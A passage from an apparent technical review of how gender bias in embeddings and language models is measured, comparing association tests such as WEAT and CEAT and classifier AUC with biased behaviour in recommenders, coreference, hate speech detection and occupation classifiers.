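The probe can also have an AUC of 1 when the effect size is zero. This would happen if all the men were on the right and all the women on the left, and each genre had one podcast on the right and one equally far to the left.

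Orgad and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind in a language model that they trained to predict people's occupations from biographies. Deleting names and gendered words from the training biographies made the gender of the person described much harder to extract, reducing compression from 4.12 to 1.70, but the CEAT effect size barely changed, from 0.22 to 0.23. Training on extra copies of biographies from the less common gender in each occupation raised compression to 8.52, while the CEAT effect size rose only to 0.29, which was not a significant change. Orgad and colleagues take this as a weakness of CEAT. The difference in labels may also explain the results, because a model can become worse at detecting a person's gender without changing how it relates the words in the association test.

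### Podcast recommendations at Spotify

Beattie and colleagues applied both kinds of measure to the part of Spotify's podcast recommender that selects candidates for each user. This part is a neural network that learns one vector per user and one per podcast. They trained it once with users' gender as an input and once without. Their data included 9,500 women and 9,500 men in the United States, and 31,181 podcasts in English.

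The study used sports and true crime as the target sets. Earlier research and Spotify's own data showed that men listened more to sports and women more to true crime, so the study was likely to find an association. It tested how much of that association remained without the gender input.

Their version of WEAT replaces gendered words with users. A podcast's association score is its mean cosine with the female users minus its mean cosine with the male users, so a positive score here means the podcast is closer to the female users. They add up the scores for each genre, subtract one total from the other to get a test statistic, and calculate an effect size as in WEAT. They also train a linear support vector machine to predict users' gender, and apply it to both users and podcasts.

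| measure | vectors tested | with gender input | without |
|---|---|---|---|
| effect size, sports and true crime | podcasts | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| accuracy for users' gender | users | 0.993 | 0.829 |
| accuracy for users' gender | average of each user's top three podcasts | 0.832 | 0.829 |
| sports podcasts classed as male | podcasts | 91% | 91% |
| true crime podcasts classed as female | podcasts | 87% | 89% |

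Removing gender seems to have achieved almost nothing when measured only by the effect size, but the classifier results for user vectors show a clear improvement, with the error rate rising from under 1% to about 17%.

The rest of the table helps explain the disagreement. Every measure based on podcast vectors barely changed, including the accuracy of predicting users' gender from their top three podcasts. Only the accuracy for users' own vectors dropped sharply, probably because the gender input feeds directly into a user's vector. A podcast's vector reflects gender mainly through who listens to it, and removing the input does not change the listening data. The remaining accuracy of 0.829 shows that those data and the other inputs still reveal most users' gender.

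The raw test statistic fell by about 22%, from 612 to 481. The published figures suggest that the male and female averages moved about 13% closer together, while the gap between the genres along the gender direction shrank by about 9%. The spread of the podcasts along that direction shrank by about 8%, which offset most of the change in the gap, so the effect size fell by less than 2%.

Beattie and colleagues attribute most of the raw statistic to sports, which totaled −521 with gender as an input, compared with 91 for true crime. They conclude that sports podcasts are much more biased than true crime podcasts. However, the totals depend on the number of podcasts in each genre, and the figures imply that there were about 3.4 times as many sports podcasts. The average association per podcast was only about 1.7 times as strong for sports as for true crime.

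The unequal sets also affect the conversion to AUC. The formula for equal sets would convert an effect size of 1.81 to an AUC of 0.999, but the formula for unequal sets gives about 0.98, and about 0.97 after gender is removed. These estimates assume normally distributed scores with equal variances. They measure how well the gender direction separates sports from true crime, not how well it separates men from women.

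For users, the study reports accuracy but not AUC. With groups of equal size, an accuracy of 0.829 is compatible with any AUC from about 0.66 to 1. If the scores in each group were normally distributed with equal variances and the cutoff was halfway between the group means, the AUC would be about 0.91.

Reporting accuracy instead of AUC makes some of the other results harder to interpret. When the classifier used each user's top three podcasts, removing the gender input reduced the share of women classed as male from 17.9% to 11.3%, but raised the share of men classed as female from 15.7% to 23.7%. The pattern was similar for individual podcasts. In the band starting at 70% male listeners, the share classed as male fell from 87% to 75%, while podcasts with mostly female listeners were classed as female more often. AUC could be used to distinguish between two possible explanations, that the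 classifier became worse at ranking podcasts by gender or that only its cutoff shifted.

### How the direction changed Spotify's results

Beattie and colleagues also adapted RIPA. Their version, R-RIPA, averages the cosine between each podcast in a genre and a gender direction that the analyst chooses. Unlike the original RIPA, it ignores the lengths of the podcast vectors. The effect size is the difference between the two genres' averages, divided by the standard deviation of the cosines across both genres.

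They tried five directions:

| source of the gender direction | effect size with gender input | effect size without |
|---|---|---|
| difference between the average woman and the average man | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| classifier trained on 12,000 random users | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| classifier trained on the 400 most gendered users | 1.79 | 1.34 |
| classifier trained on the 5,000 most gendered users | 1.81 | 1.76 |
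| principal component of random male–female pairs | 0.49 | 1.43 |

The difference between averages gives the same results as the WEAT version, as the algebra predicts. The other directions can change the conclusion. Removing gender appears to increase the association slightly when the classifier is trained on random users, but to reduce it considerably when the classifier is trained on the 400 most gendered users.

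The classifier trained on random users may have relied on a part of the user vectors that stored the gender input directly and had little to do with podcasts. Without that input, it would have had to rely on listening habits, which would bring its direction closer to the difference between podcast genres. This explanation fits the measured angles, since the classifier's direction was about 38 degrees from the difference between averages when gender was an input and about 27 degrees when it was not. The study did not test the explanation directly.

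The direction from the 400 most gendered users became less trustworthy after the researchers removed gender as an input. They had selected these users because they were close to the difference between averages. With gender included, the classifier's direction was almost identical to that difference, with a cosine of 0.98. Without gender, the cosine fell to 0.38 and the classifier was right for only 73.6% of test users. Its lower effect size of 1.34 may therefore reflect a poor gender direction rather than a weaker association.

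The direction from random pairs failed altogether. It was almost at right angles to the difference between the average man and the average woman, with a cosine of 0.03 with gender as an input and 0.06 without. Bolukbasi and colleagues had used pairs such as "she" and "he", whose vectors differ mainly in gender. A random man and a random woman also differ in age, taste and listening habits, and the first principal component follows whatever varies most. Standard principal component analysis software also first subtracts the average of the pair differences, which for random pairs is roughly the difference between the average man and the average woman.

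Beattie and colleagues used three significance tests to detect bad directions. The tests checked whether male and female users had different cosines with the direction, whether users' cosines with it differed from their cosines with a random direction, and whether they differed from random vectors' cosines with it. The direction from random pairs passed the first two tests but failed the third, so they rejected it. With 19,000 users, even a tiny difference between men and women can be statistically significant, so passing the first test is weak evidence that a direction represents gender.

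The rejected direction still gave an effect size of 1.43 without the gender input, which looks like a strong gender association. Sports and true crime podcasts differ in many ways, and a direction that captures any of these differences can separate them. Before interpreting an R-RIPA effect size, an analyst should check how well the direction separates male from female users who weren't used to choose it, and calculate the effect size for a few hundred random directions as a baseline.

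## Whether association scores predict biased behaviour

Work on debiasing embeddings usually assumes that weaker gender association in the vectors means less biased behaviour in the systems that use them. This would let a company check one embedding instead of testing every search engine and classifier built on it, but if the assumption is wrong, the company could reduce its WEAT effect size to zero and still turn away qualified women.

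Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to look for human-like associations in embeddings, not to forecast behaviour. Later researchers began using it to predict behaviour, a shift that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call "a somewhat muddy logical journey". They counted 34 conference papers from 2020 onwards that used WEAT or SEAT. Orgad and Belinkov found that a third of the papers they reviewed reported only intrinsic measures.

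### Making embeddings more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of bias are correlated, which required many embeddings with different amounts of bias. They trained word2vec and fastText on Wikipedia and on tweets, then weakened or strengthened the gender associations in two ways.

Dataset balancing changes the text before training. It weakens a stereotype by deleting some of the sentences that fit it, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", and strengthens the stereotype by deleting sentences that go against it. The other method, Attract-Repel, changes the finished vectors by pulling some word pairs together and pushing others apart. For debiasing, it moves "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst". The researchers avoided hard debiasing because it leaves most words with the same neighbours, so they expected it to lower WEAT scores without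 affecting behaviour.

The researchers calculated the effect sizes of the three gender tests for each embedding, then trained a system on the embedding without changing its vectors. For coreference, they used WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone in a stereotypical or anti-stereotypical job. For hate speech in English, they labelled ten thousand test tweets by hand as aimed at men, women or neither. They also tested hate speech detection in Spanish. They measured bias as the gap between two groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) or in recall (the share of true cases it finds).

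| task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference | moderate positive correlation | none |
| English hate speech | none overall | none overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | none positive | none positive, moderate negative for precision |

The only clear success was coreference with word2vec, where one would most expect it because both the WEAT lists and WinoBias concern work. The researchers attribute fastText's failure to how it builds vectors from fragments of words. "Childish" shares fragments with "child", so changing one word also affects others in ways that are hard to foresee.

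English hate speech showed no overall correlation, but the relationship for recall depended on the debiasing method. As the effect size rose, the recall gap widened among embeddings changed by Attract-Repel and narrowed among those changed by dataset balancing. A lower WEAT score after debiasing therefore does not by itself show whether the system's behaviour became more or less biased.

Even the direction of bias depended on the algorithm, although both embeddings came from the same kind of Twitter data. Before any debiasing, the fastText detector was 10 points more precise for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, while the word2vec detector was 4 points less precise. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that nobody should use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing, and recommend testing applications directly.

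### Matching the words to the task

Katô and Miyao doubted that this was a fair test. One of the WEAT lists compares maths with the arts, whereas WinoBias is about jobs such as physician and secretary. An embedding can place "maths" closer to "he" without doing the same for "physician", so a weak correlation between WEAT and WinoBias results might reveal little about WEAT itself.

They therefore took the test words from each task's own data. For coreference, the target sets were WinoBias's stereotypically male and female jobs, and the attribute sets were "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". For hate speech, they looked for words typical of hateful tweets by calculating each word's pointwise mutual information:

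PMI(w, hateful) = log₂ [ p(w | hateful) / p(w) ]

A word that makes up 0.4% of the words in hateful tweets and 0.1% of the words in all tweets has a PMI of 2. They left out words that occurred in fewer than ten tweets, took the 40 highest-scoring words and picked suitable ones by hand. They found the non-hateful words, and the words typical of tweets about men or women, in a similar way.

They then made 45 embeddings by running dataset balancing and Attract-Repel at different strengths. These are the rank correlations between the WEAT effect size and the gap in F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

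| task | embedding | matched words | career / family | maths / arts | science / arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coreference, no grammatical clue | word2vec | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| | fastText | 0.91 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| coreference, with grammatical clue | word2vec | 0.91 | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.14 |
| | fastText | 0.89 | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| hate speech, men / women | word2vec | 0.21 | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
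| | fastText | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

For coreference, the correlation between association scores and biased behaviour ranges from almost none to very strong, depending on the choice of words. FastText now does as well as word2vec, so word fragments were probably not the main problem.

The matched column also differs from the others in which words Katô and Miyao moved. They debiased each set of embeddings with an expanded version of the words they later tested, so they moved "physician" and "secretary" in the matched column and words for careers, maths and science in the others. The high correlations therefore show that moving "physician" away from "he" changes both the WEAT score and the system's answers about physicians. It is less clear that WEAT could rank unaltered embeddings from several suppliers.

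Even when the correlation is high, a system can be biased at an association score of zero. If the F1 gap were always 0.1 plus 0.05 times the effect size, the correlation would be perfect, but a system using an embedding with an effect size of zero would still have a gap of 0.1. Katô and Miyao found that the coreference system still had an F1 gap of about 0.1 at a WEAT score of zero, so they advise against replacing the coreference test with WEAT.

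For hate speech, matching the words hardly helped, but F1 is a poor measure here. If words about men are close to hateful words, the detector will flag more tweets aimed at men, so it will find more of the real hate speech but also raise more false alarms. Recall for men goes up, precision goes down, and F1 may barely change. If association is linked to behaviour, it should therefore correlate positively with recall and negatively with precision. Katô and Miyao also compared white-sounding tweets with African-American-sounding ones, and there the signs should be reversed because of how they ordered the word sets.

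| comparison | embedding | precision gap | recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| men / women | word2vec | −0.11 | 0.33 |
| | fastText | −0.14 | 0.21 |
| white / African-American | word2vec | 0.24 | −0.20 |
| | fastText | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Katô and Miyao say that these results do not match their expectations well, since the correlations are small and only one, 0.33, is significant. But all eight have the expected sign. They are not independent, because each pair comes from the same detectors, but they look more like a weak link than no link. The link could be weak partly because a tweet containing a hateful word is not always hate speech, so the meanings of single words only partly determine whether a tweet is hateful.

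### Language models

Between 2021 and 2022, three groups asked the same question about BERT and similar models. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 of them. They used CEAT with pleasant and unpleasant words, then repeated it with toxic and non-toxic words to match the toxicity tasks better. These are the correlations for gender:

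| behaviour | CEAT, pleasant words | CEAT, toxic words |
|---|---|---|
| false alarms in toxicity detection | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| false alarms in hate speech detection | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | −0.46 |

The correlation of 0.91 is striking, but it is the highest of many, and the researchers had to leave seven of the 19 models out of the text generation tests. Matching words also did not guarantee a high correlation. Pleasantness is close to sentiment, but their correlation was −0.03.

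Their score for each model is the variance of its scores across groups, which also ignores the direction of bias. For two groups, this variance is a quarter of the squared difference, so a model that writes more toxic text about women gets the same score as one that writes more toxic text about men by the same margin. Two measures could therefore correlate well even if they indicated bias in opposite directions.

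Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, trained five language models to predict people's occupations from their biographies, and tested how several intrinsic scores correlated with the gap in correct predictions between men and women. Most of the correlations were negative. The researchers write that they expected this because a larger gap means more bias. This explanation is puzzling because WEAT-style scores also rise with bias, so a valid score should correlate positively with the gap unless one of the two has its sign reversed. The researchers advise against embedding-based measures in general, but make an exception for Tan and Celis's version of SEAT, which uses the test word's vector, because it correlated strongly with the gap.

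The most informative of these studies altered one model instead of comparing different models. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) used RoBERTa to classify biographies without pronouns into 28 occupations. Instead of using WEAT, they measured intrinsic bias by comparing the probabilities the model gave "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse", corrected for how likely each pronoun was regardless of occupation. This measure covered the same 28 occupations as the classification task, so both tested the same concepts.

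Researchers subtracted gender directions from RoBERTa's word embeddings before training it on the biographies. The preference for stereotyped pronouns shrank, but the trained classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography was about a man. Even at 50 times the normal amount of debiasing, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.96 with the original pattern. A RoBERTa that started with random weights, and so had not been trained on any text before the biographies, showed a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.93.

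Before any of these changes, intrinsic and extrinsic bias correlated at 0.43 across the 28 occupations. A regression suggested that most of this correlation came from the biographies used for training. A 10% rise in the share of women's biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of correct predictions for women to correct predictions for men. Lowering the pronoun preference by 0.3, about as much as debiasing did for nurses, was associated with a 0.5% change in that ratio.

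The training data may still be hard to fix. When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the pattern of bias stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. The share of women is only a rough guide to what the classifier learns, because the biographies of male and female surgeons, for example, can also differ in their wording.

In a second task, detecting toxic comments, the pretrained model's associations mattered more. The researchers removed every comment that mentioned terms such as "gay" from the training data. RoBERTa still treated these terms much as before, whereas a version that started from random weights lost the pattern. RoBERTa had presumably learned the association in pretraining, and the new data contained no examples that could correct it.

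### Prompting, retrieval and decisions

Many newer systems use a model without retraining it for the task. Users give a language model instructions, or a search engine compares vectors directly. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) correctly points out that the early studies concern tasks quite unlike these.

Prompted models seem to keep more of their original bias than retrained ones. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* tested models such as Mistral and found a link between bias before and after prompting, which the retraining studies had not found for retraining. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) also reports that bias can carry over, using the same metrics for the original and prompted models. This is a sensible way to test whether prompting changes a model, but it provides little evidence about WEAT, because two measurements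 with the same metric tend to agree more than a cosine-based score and a gap in error rates do.

For image search, *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that bias in the encoder's vectors carries over into the results. This is what the arithmetic would suggest. Suppose a search for "doctor" has these cosines with six photographs:

| photographs | cosines with "doctor" | mean |
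|---|---|---|
| men | 0.31, 0.29, 0.27 | 0.29 |
| women | 0.30, 0.26, 0.25 | 0.27 |

The association score of "doctor" is 0.02. The search engine ranks photographs by the same cosines, with no further training, so men take two of the first three places, and the man ranks higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of a man and a woman. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) compares association effect sizes with how well image models perform, not with how biased their results are, so it does not address whether association scores predict biased behaviour.

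Image generators have many more steps between the embeddings and the output, so a model can have association scores near zero and still produce gender-imbalanced images. Zhao and colleagues found this with BLIP3-o.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) is the largest recent test of whether associations predict decisions, though it covered social status rather than gender and did not use embeddings. Eight language models guessed people's social status from Chilean surnames by dividing 100 points among the possible answers. The models then scored made-up applications for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, which were identical except for the name.

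Seven of the eight models gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones. The difference was 62 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 7 for Llama 4 Maverick. Yet Gemini's decisions hardly changed with the surname, while Llama was the only model that significantly favoured elite surnames in its decisions, and the preference was small. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.201, which is weak evidence on its own because the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The stronger evidence is that in five models, including Gemini, the effect on decisions was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

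These applications contained plenty of relevant information, so the models could assess them without relying on the surname. The associations also came from answers to a prompt. Abramski and colleagues distinguish whether a bias is in the vectors or the output from how openly a model expresses it. Abdullah X compared two kinds of output, so it shows that a model can express a stereotype without acting on it, but it does not test WEAT.

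Even the bias in a model's written reasoning predicts the bias in its answers only imperfectly. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that the correlation between the two was mostly below 0.6 in five language models.

### Why the correlations are often weak

Mismatched concepts are the best-supported explanation for the weak correlations in coreference. If mismatch is the problem, correlations should rise when the test and the task use the same words and stereotype. They rose sharply in Katô and Miyao's study and more modestly in Cao and colleagues' study. But mismatch cannot explain why matching the words barely changed the correlations for hate speech detection, or why RoBERTa's occupation predictions hardly changed when its pronoun preferences for the same occupations did.

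Another explanation is that training on task data decides how much the gender in the vectors matters. Take a simple system that multiplies a vector w by learned weights u and adds up the results. If debiasing moves w by a distance δ against the gender direction g, which has length 1, the output changes by

change in output = −δ (u · g)

The gender direction g comes from the embedding, while the weights u are learned from the task data. Suppose debiasing shifts a job's vector by −0.1g. If u · g is 2, the output falls by 0.2. If u · g is 0, the output doesn't change, and if it is −1, the output rises by 0.1. The same debiasing can therefore reduce bias in one system and increase it in another. Image search has no learned weights, so the link between association scores and biased behaviour should be closest there. It should be weaker in systems with a lot of task training. The results for retrieval,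 prompting and RoBERTa fit this pattern, although they come from different studies with different measures.

Noise weakens correlations as well. Reliability is the share of a score's variation that would reappear if someone measured the same thing again, and the standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If association scores and measures of behaviour had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, noise would make a true correlation of 0.8 between them look like 0.44. Delobelle and colleagues ran SEAT on 20 random selections of professions, using templates such as "There is the [word]" and "The [word] is there". These two templates contain the same words, but their scores had a slightly negative correlation when the researchers used sentence vectors. Faults in the word lists add to the noise. Generated text is noisy too. Cao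 and colleagues found that raising GPT-2's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, increased the share of negative sentences from 4.6% to 15.6%.

Some measures of behaviour also depend on who is in the test data. For example, a classifier might recognise 80% of nurses and mistake 2% of other people for nurses, regardless of gender. If 90 of 1,000 women and 10 of 1,000 men are nurses, its precision is 0.80 for women and 0.29 for men. Orgad and Belinkov compared gaps in precision with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test data and −0.89 after they removed biographies to leave equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. An association score that predicts the gaps on one version of the test data is therefore unlikely to predict them on the other.

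Noise makes real correlations look weaker. If it were the main problem, averaging over many word lists, templates and training runs would raise the measured correlations. Noise would not consistently reverse their sign, so it is a poor explanation for repeated negative correlations.

Correlations may also be low because the models differ too little in association. Suppose that the behaviour gap rises by one unit for each unit of association, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. If association has a standard deviation of 2 across the models, the correlation is 0.89. If it has a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation drops to 0.29, even though the behaviour gap still rises by one unit for each unit of association. Katô and Miyao make this criticism of the comparison of 19 language models, none of which had been debiased. But a narrow range cannot be the only explanation,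 because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues deliberately created a wide range of bias and still found no consistent link.

Small numbers of models cause a separate problem, because the correlation must be very high before it can be told apart from chance:

| models compared | smallest significant correlation (two-sided, 5%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 19 | 0.46 |
| 45 | 0.29 |

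A comparison of five or eight models will miss most moderate correlations, so finding "no significant correlation" in such a study is weak evidence that WEAT has no predictive value.

The WEAT effect size is an odd choice for these studies, because a system's output depends on the size of the difference in association, which the effect size does not measure. Future studies could, with little extra work, also correlate behaviour with the raw difference in mean association scores.

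Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that association and fair treatment are separate properties, and that research in psychology and sociology gives good reason to expect no correlation between them. They also found none across widely used language models. If they are right, even a perfect measure of association would not predict biased behaviour. The surname experiment fits this view well, but the coreference results included correlations as high as 0.9. The link seems more likely to vary from system to system, depending on how directly the output uses the associations that the test measures.

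An analyst who wants to use WEAT as an early warning of biased behaviour should therefore check that it predicts such behaviour in the system they are studying. They can do this by matching the test words to the task, making versions of the embedding with more and less bias, and measuring how the system behaves with each. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues observe that finding a set-up in which the score is predictive may take as much effort as testing the application directly.

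### A description of language and culture

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to measure bias in models, but still consider it a good descriptive tool for computational social science and for studying bias in human texts. A historian who wants to know whether newspapers linked science with men can use an embedding to summarise more text than anyone could read, without assuming anything about hiring software.

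The evidence for this use is better. Caliskan and colleagues found that gender-association scores for occupations closely followed employment figures, and Brunet and colleagues traced an embedding's gender association to particular newspaper articles.

For a study of this kind, the researcher should train the embedding on the texts it examines. A public embedding trained on web pages mixes too many writers and decades to describe a particular community. To compare two periods, the researcher should also use the same algorithm and settings for both, and similar amounts of text, because word frequencies affect the scores. Texts reflect the people who wrote and published them. If obituaries of male engineers strengthen the association between men and science, the result may reflect whom a newspaper chose to commemorate more than what its readers believed.

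The link with culture also explains how WEAT scores can appear to predict biased behaviour even when the bias they measure does not cause it. Steed and colleagues suggest that the same stereotypes appear in both the text used to pretrain a language model and the biographies later used to train it to predict occupations. The vector for "surgeon" is then closer to male words, and the classifier misclassifies female surgeons. Changing the vectors does not help, because the classifier learns the same pattern again from the biographies.

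## Whether classifier AUC predicts biased behaviour

A high classifier AUC shows that gender can be recovered from an embedding, but a system built on the embedding may not use that information. For example, a recruitment system could treat men and women alike even if its vectors reveal every applicant's gender.

### Information that is present and information that a system uses

Suppose that each applicant's vector contains just two numbers. One is experience, which follows the same normal curve for men and women, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other is gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The recruitment system calculates

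score = experience + c × gender

and passes everyone who scores above 1. The results depend on the weight c:

| weight c | AUC from the vectors | AUC from the system's scores | men who pass | women who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.56 | 18% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 31% | 7% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 50% | 2% |

The vectors are the same in every row, so a probe always reaches an AUC of 1. Whether the system discriminates depends on c, which is part of the system rather than the embedding.

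### The upper limit and its exceptions

Decodability limits how much recommendations can reveal about users' gender, which is one kind of biased behaviour. Suppose someone can guess users' gender from their recommendations with an AUC of 0.8. Anyone with the embeddings and the recommender could produce the same recommendations and make the same guesses, so the best possible classifier on the embeddings must have an AUC of at least 0.8. This is an example of the data-processing inequality. If even the best possible classifier has an AUC of 0.5, the recommendations cannot reveal gender at all.

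The argument requires the best possible classifier, and a logistic regression may perform much worse. Suppose a streaming service has equal numbers of users at four points in its embedding space, with men at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and women at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Every linear score ranks exactly half of the man–woman pairs correctly, so a logistic regression has an AUC of 0.5. But the service could use a linear classifier with four outputs to give each point its own home page. Each page would have users of only one gender, so gender could be predicted perfectly from the page.

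This example follows a construction in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022). Choosing the highest of a linear layer's scores is not a linear operation, so the choice can reveal information that a linear probe missed, even though the raw scores cannot. Earlier research had assumed that a linear layer could not recover such information.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove a more reassuring result for systems with only two possible outputs. If no linear cutoff predicts gender better than a constant guess, a linear yes-or-no decision doesn't help predict it either. A probe AUC of 0.5 doesn't guarantee this condition. In the streaming example, the rule "first number plus second number above 1" selects half the men and none of the women.

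The limit also assumes that the outputs depend only on the embedding. If a recruitment system also reads the original CV, its decisions can reveal more about gender than the vectors do.

Finally, the limit applies to differences in outputs and not to differences in errors. Suppose a diagnostic system's vectors record only whether a scan shows a shadow:

| | shadow, ill | shadow, healthy | no shadow, ill | no shadow, healthy |
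|---|---|---|---|---|
| men | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| women | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

Half of the men and half of the women have a shadow, so no classifier can recover gender from these vectors. But a system that diagnoses illness from the shadow misses 5 of the 50 ill men (10%) and 20 of the 50 ill women (40%). The problem would have shown up in the conditional AUC among ill people, which is 0.65.

*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) concludes that removing demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Vectors with the same distribution in every group guarantee equal rates of positive predictions, and vectors with the same distribution in every group among people with the same diagnosis guarantee equal error rates. Equal treatment requires neither condition, because a system can ignore the differences between groups,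 as the recruitment system with a weight of 0 does. The paper also concludes that a model may need some demographic information to diagnose every group well.

### Films recommended to men and women

Vassøy and colleagues ran the most direct test of embedding AUC as a measure of behaviour. They compared how well gender could be predicted from users' vectors and from the films recommended to them. They used MovieLens and many synthetic datasets, in which they could control how much the tastes of two groups overlapped. No user appeared in both the training and the test data.

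The basic recommender was a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the list of films a user likes into a vector and predicts other films from that vector. The researchers compared it with several versions designed to hide the user's gender. Two, VAERel and VAE2Adv, add and remove films from the user's list until gender is hard to guess. Another, VAEAfrl*, trains a filter to remove gender from the vector, alongside a classifier trained to detect it.

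The researchers used logistic regression to measure the AUC from the vectors. For the recommendations, they predicted gender from each user's top 40 films in two ways. One was a neural network that took the whole list as input. The simpler method calculated the share of each film's audience that belonged to the smaller gender group, and used the median share across the 40 films as the user's score. A user with a median of 0.35 is more likely to belong to the smaller group than a user with a median of 0.20.

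On MovieLens, the AUC from the recommendations approached 0.5 when the AUC from the vectors was still around 0.6. The same happened when the classifiers predicted age group instead of gender. A ranked list discards much of the information in a vector, so two users with slightly different vectors can easily receive the same 40 films. Once the lists no longer differ by gender, making the vectors more neutral can only make the recommendations less accurate.

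Recommenders with the same embedding AUC also differed in how much their recommendations revealed about gender. On MovieLens, the filter produced more neutral recommendations than list editing at a given embedding AUC. On synthetic data with more similar tastes, list editing produced the more neutral ones, and VAERel matched the filter's recommendation AUC even though its embedding AUC was about 0.04 higher. A company that chose between the filter and list editing by embedding AUC could therefore pick the one with more gendered recommendations.

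Embedding AUC was more useful for comparing versions of the same recommender. As the researchers increased the weight on fairness, the embedding AUC and the AUC from the audience shares tended to fall together. In the synthetic data, the basic recommender's audience-share AUC rose almost linearly with its embedding AUC. Reducing gender information in the vectors therefore made recommendations more alike, even though the embedding AUC was a poor predictor of how alike they were.

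The figure of 0.6 shouldn't be treated as a safe threshold. In the synthetic data with more similar tastes, none of the recommenders came close to 0.5 on the audience-share measure. Classifying lists of films is also difficult, and in simple trials where averaging the audience shares would have given an AUC of about 0.6, the neural network often scored no higher than 0.5. Vassøy and colleagues sensibly advise trusting whichever method gives the higher AUC, but both could miss a real difference, and neither covers films below the top 40.

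They also write that embedding AUC will always be an upper bound on recommendation AUC. This isn't strictly true of their recommenders, which skip films the user has already liked, so the recommendations depend on the user's history as well as the vector. Their popularity baseline, which recommends the most popular films a user hasn't yet seen and uses neither gender nor an embedding, shows that this history can matter. In some synthetic datasets, it recommended films favoured by one group more often to the other, because many members of the first group had already seen them.

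Some earlier studies reported a perfect embedding AUC of 0.5 on datasets like MovieLens, whereas the best model here reached about 0.6. Vassøy and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models were tested. A model can learn to hide the gender of the users it was trained on without learning to hide it for new users, and an overfitted probe can also score 0.5 on new users because it has learned nothing that generalizes.

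### Compression as a warning of hidden bias

The best evidence that decodability predicts biased behaviour comes from Orgad and colleagues, who measured decodability with compression instead of AUC. They trained RoBERTa on two tasks, coreference and predicting occupations from biographies, and debiased the training data in several ways. Then they tested how much of the variation in biased behaviour could be explained by compression.

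For coreference, the probe's compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, compared with 25% for CEAT. This is a strong result, but the models fall into two clusters. The two training methods that added gender-swapped copies of the text gave compressions of 1.50 and 1.54 and gaps of 2.3 and 2.4 points. Without those copies, the compressions were 1.98 and 2.07 and the gaps were 6.6 and 7.3 points. Repeating each method with different random seeds adds data points, but there are still only a few independent comparisons. The probe was also trained to predict the stereotypical gender of professions, using the same sentences that tested the system's behaviour, so it measured something much closer to the bias than an ordinary gender probe does.

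The link was much weaker for occupations, where the probe predicted the gender of the person in the biography. The researchers calculated how much more often the system recognised women than men in each occupation, then correlated these gaps with the share of women in the occupation. Compression accounted for only 5% of the variation in this correlation.

They then froze RoBERTa and retrained only its final classification layer on the original biographies:

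| biographies used to train RoBERTa | compression | correlation before retraining | correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| balanced by removing some | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| balanced by repeating some | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing biographies to balance the genders seemed to eliminate much of the bias, but retraining the final layer brought most of it back. This was somewhat predictable from the compression of 3.57, which showed that the vectors still contained nearly as much gender information as before. After retraining, compression accounted for 30% of the variation in the correlation.

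In another test, Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa's pretrained vectors unchanged and trained only a classification layer on balanced biographies. The vectors had a compression of 10.12, higher than any in the table, but the correlation between recognition gaps and the share of women was only 0.15. The classification layer made little use of the gender information in the vectors.

Decodability therefore seems more useful as a warning about what could happen when someone reuses an embedding than as a measure of the current system. A company that publishes embeddings for others to build on has more reason to worry about a high AUC than a company that uses its embeddings only in its own system. It is unknown whether AUC would work as well as compression in these experiments.

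### Chest X-rays

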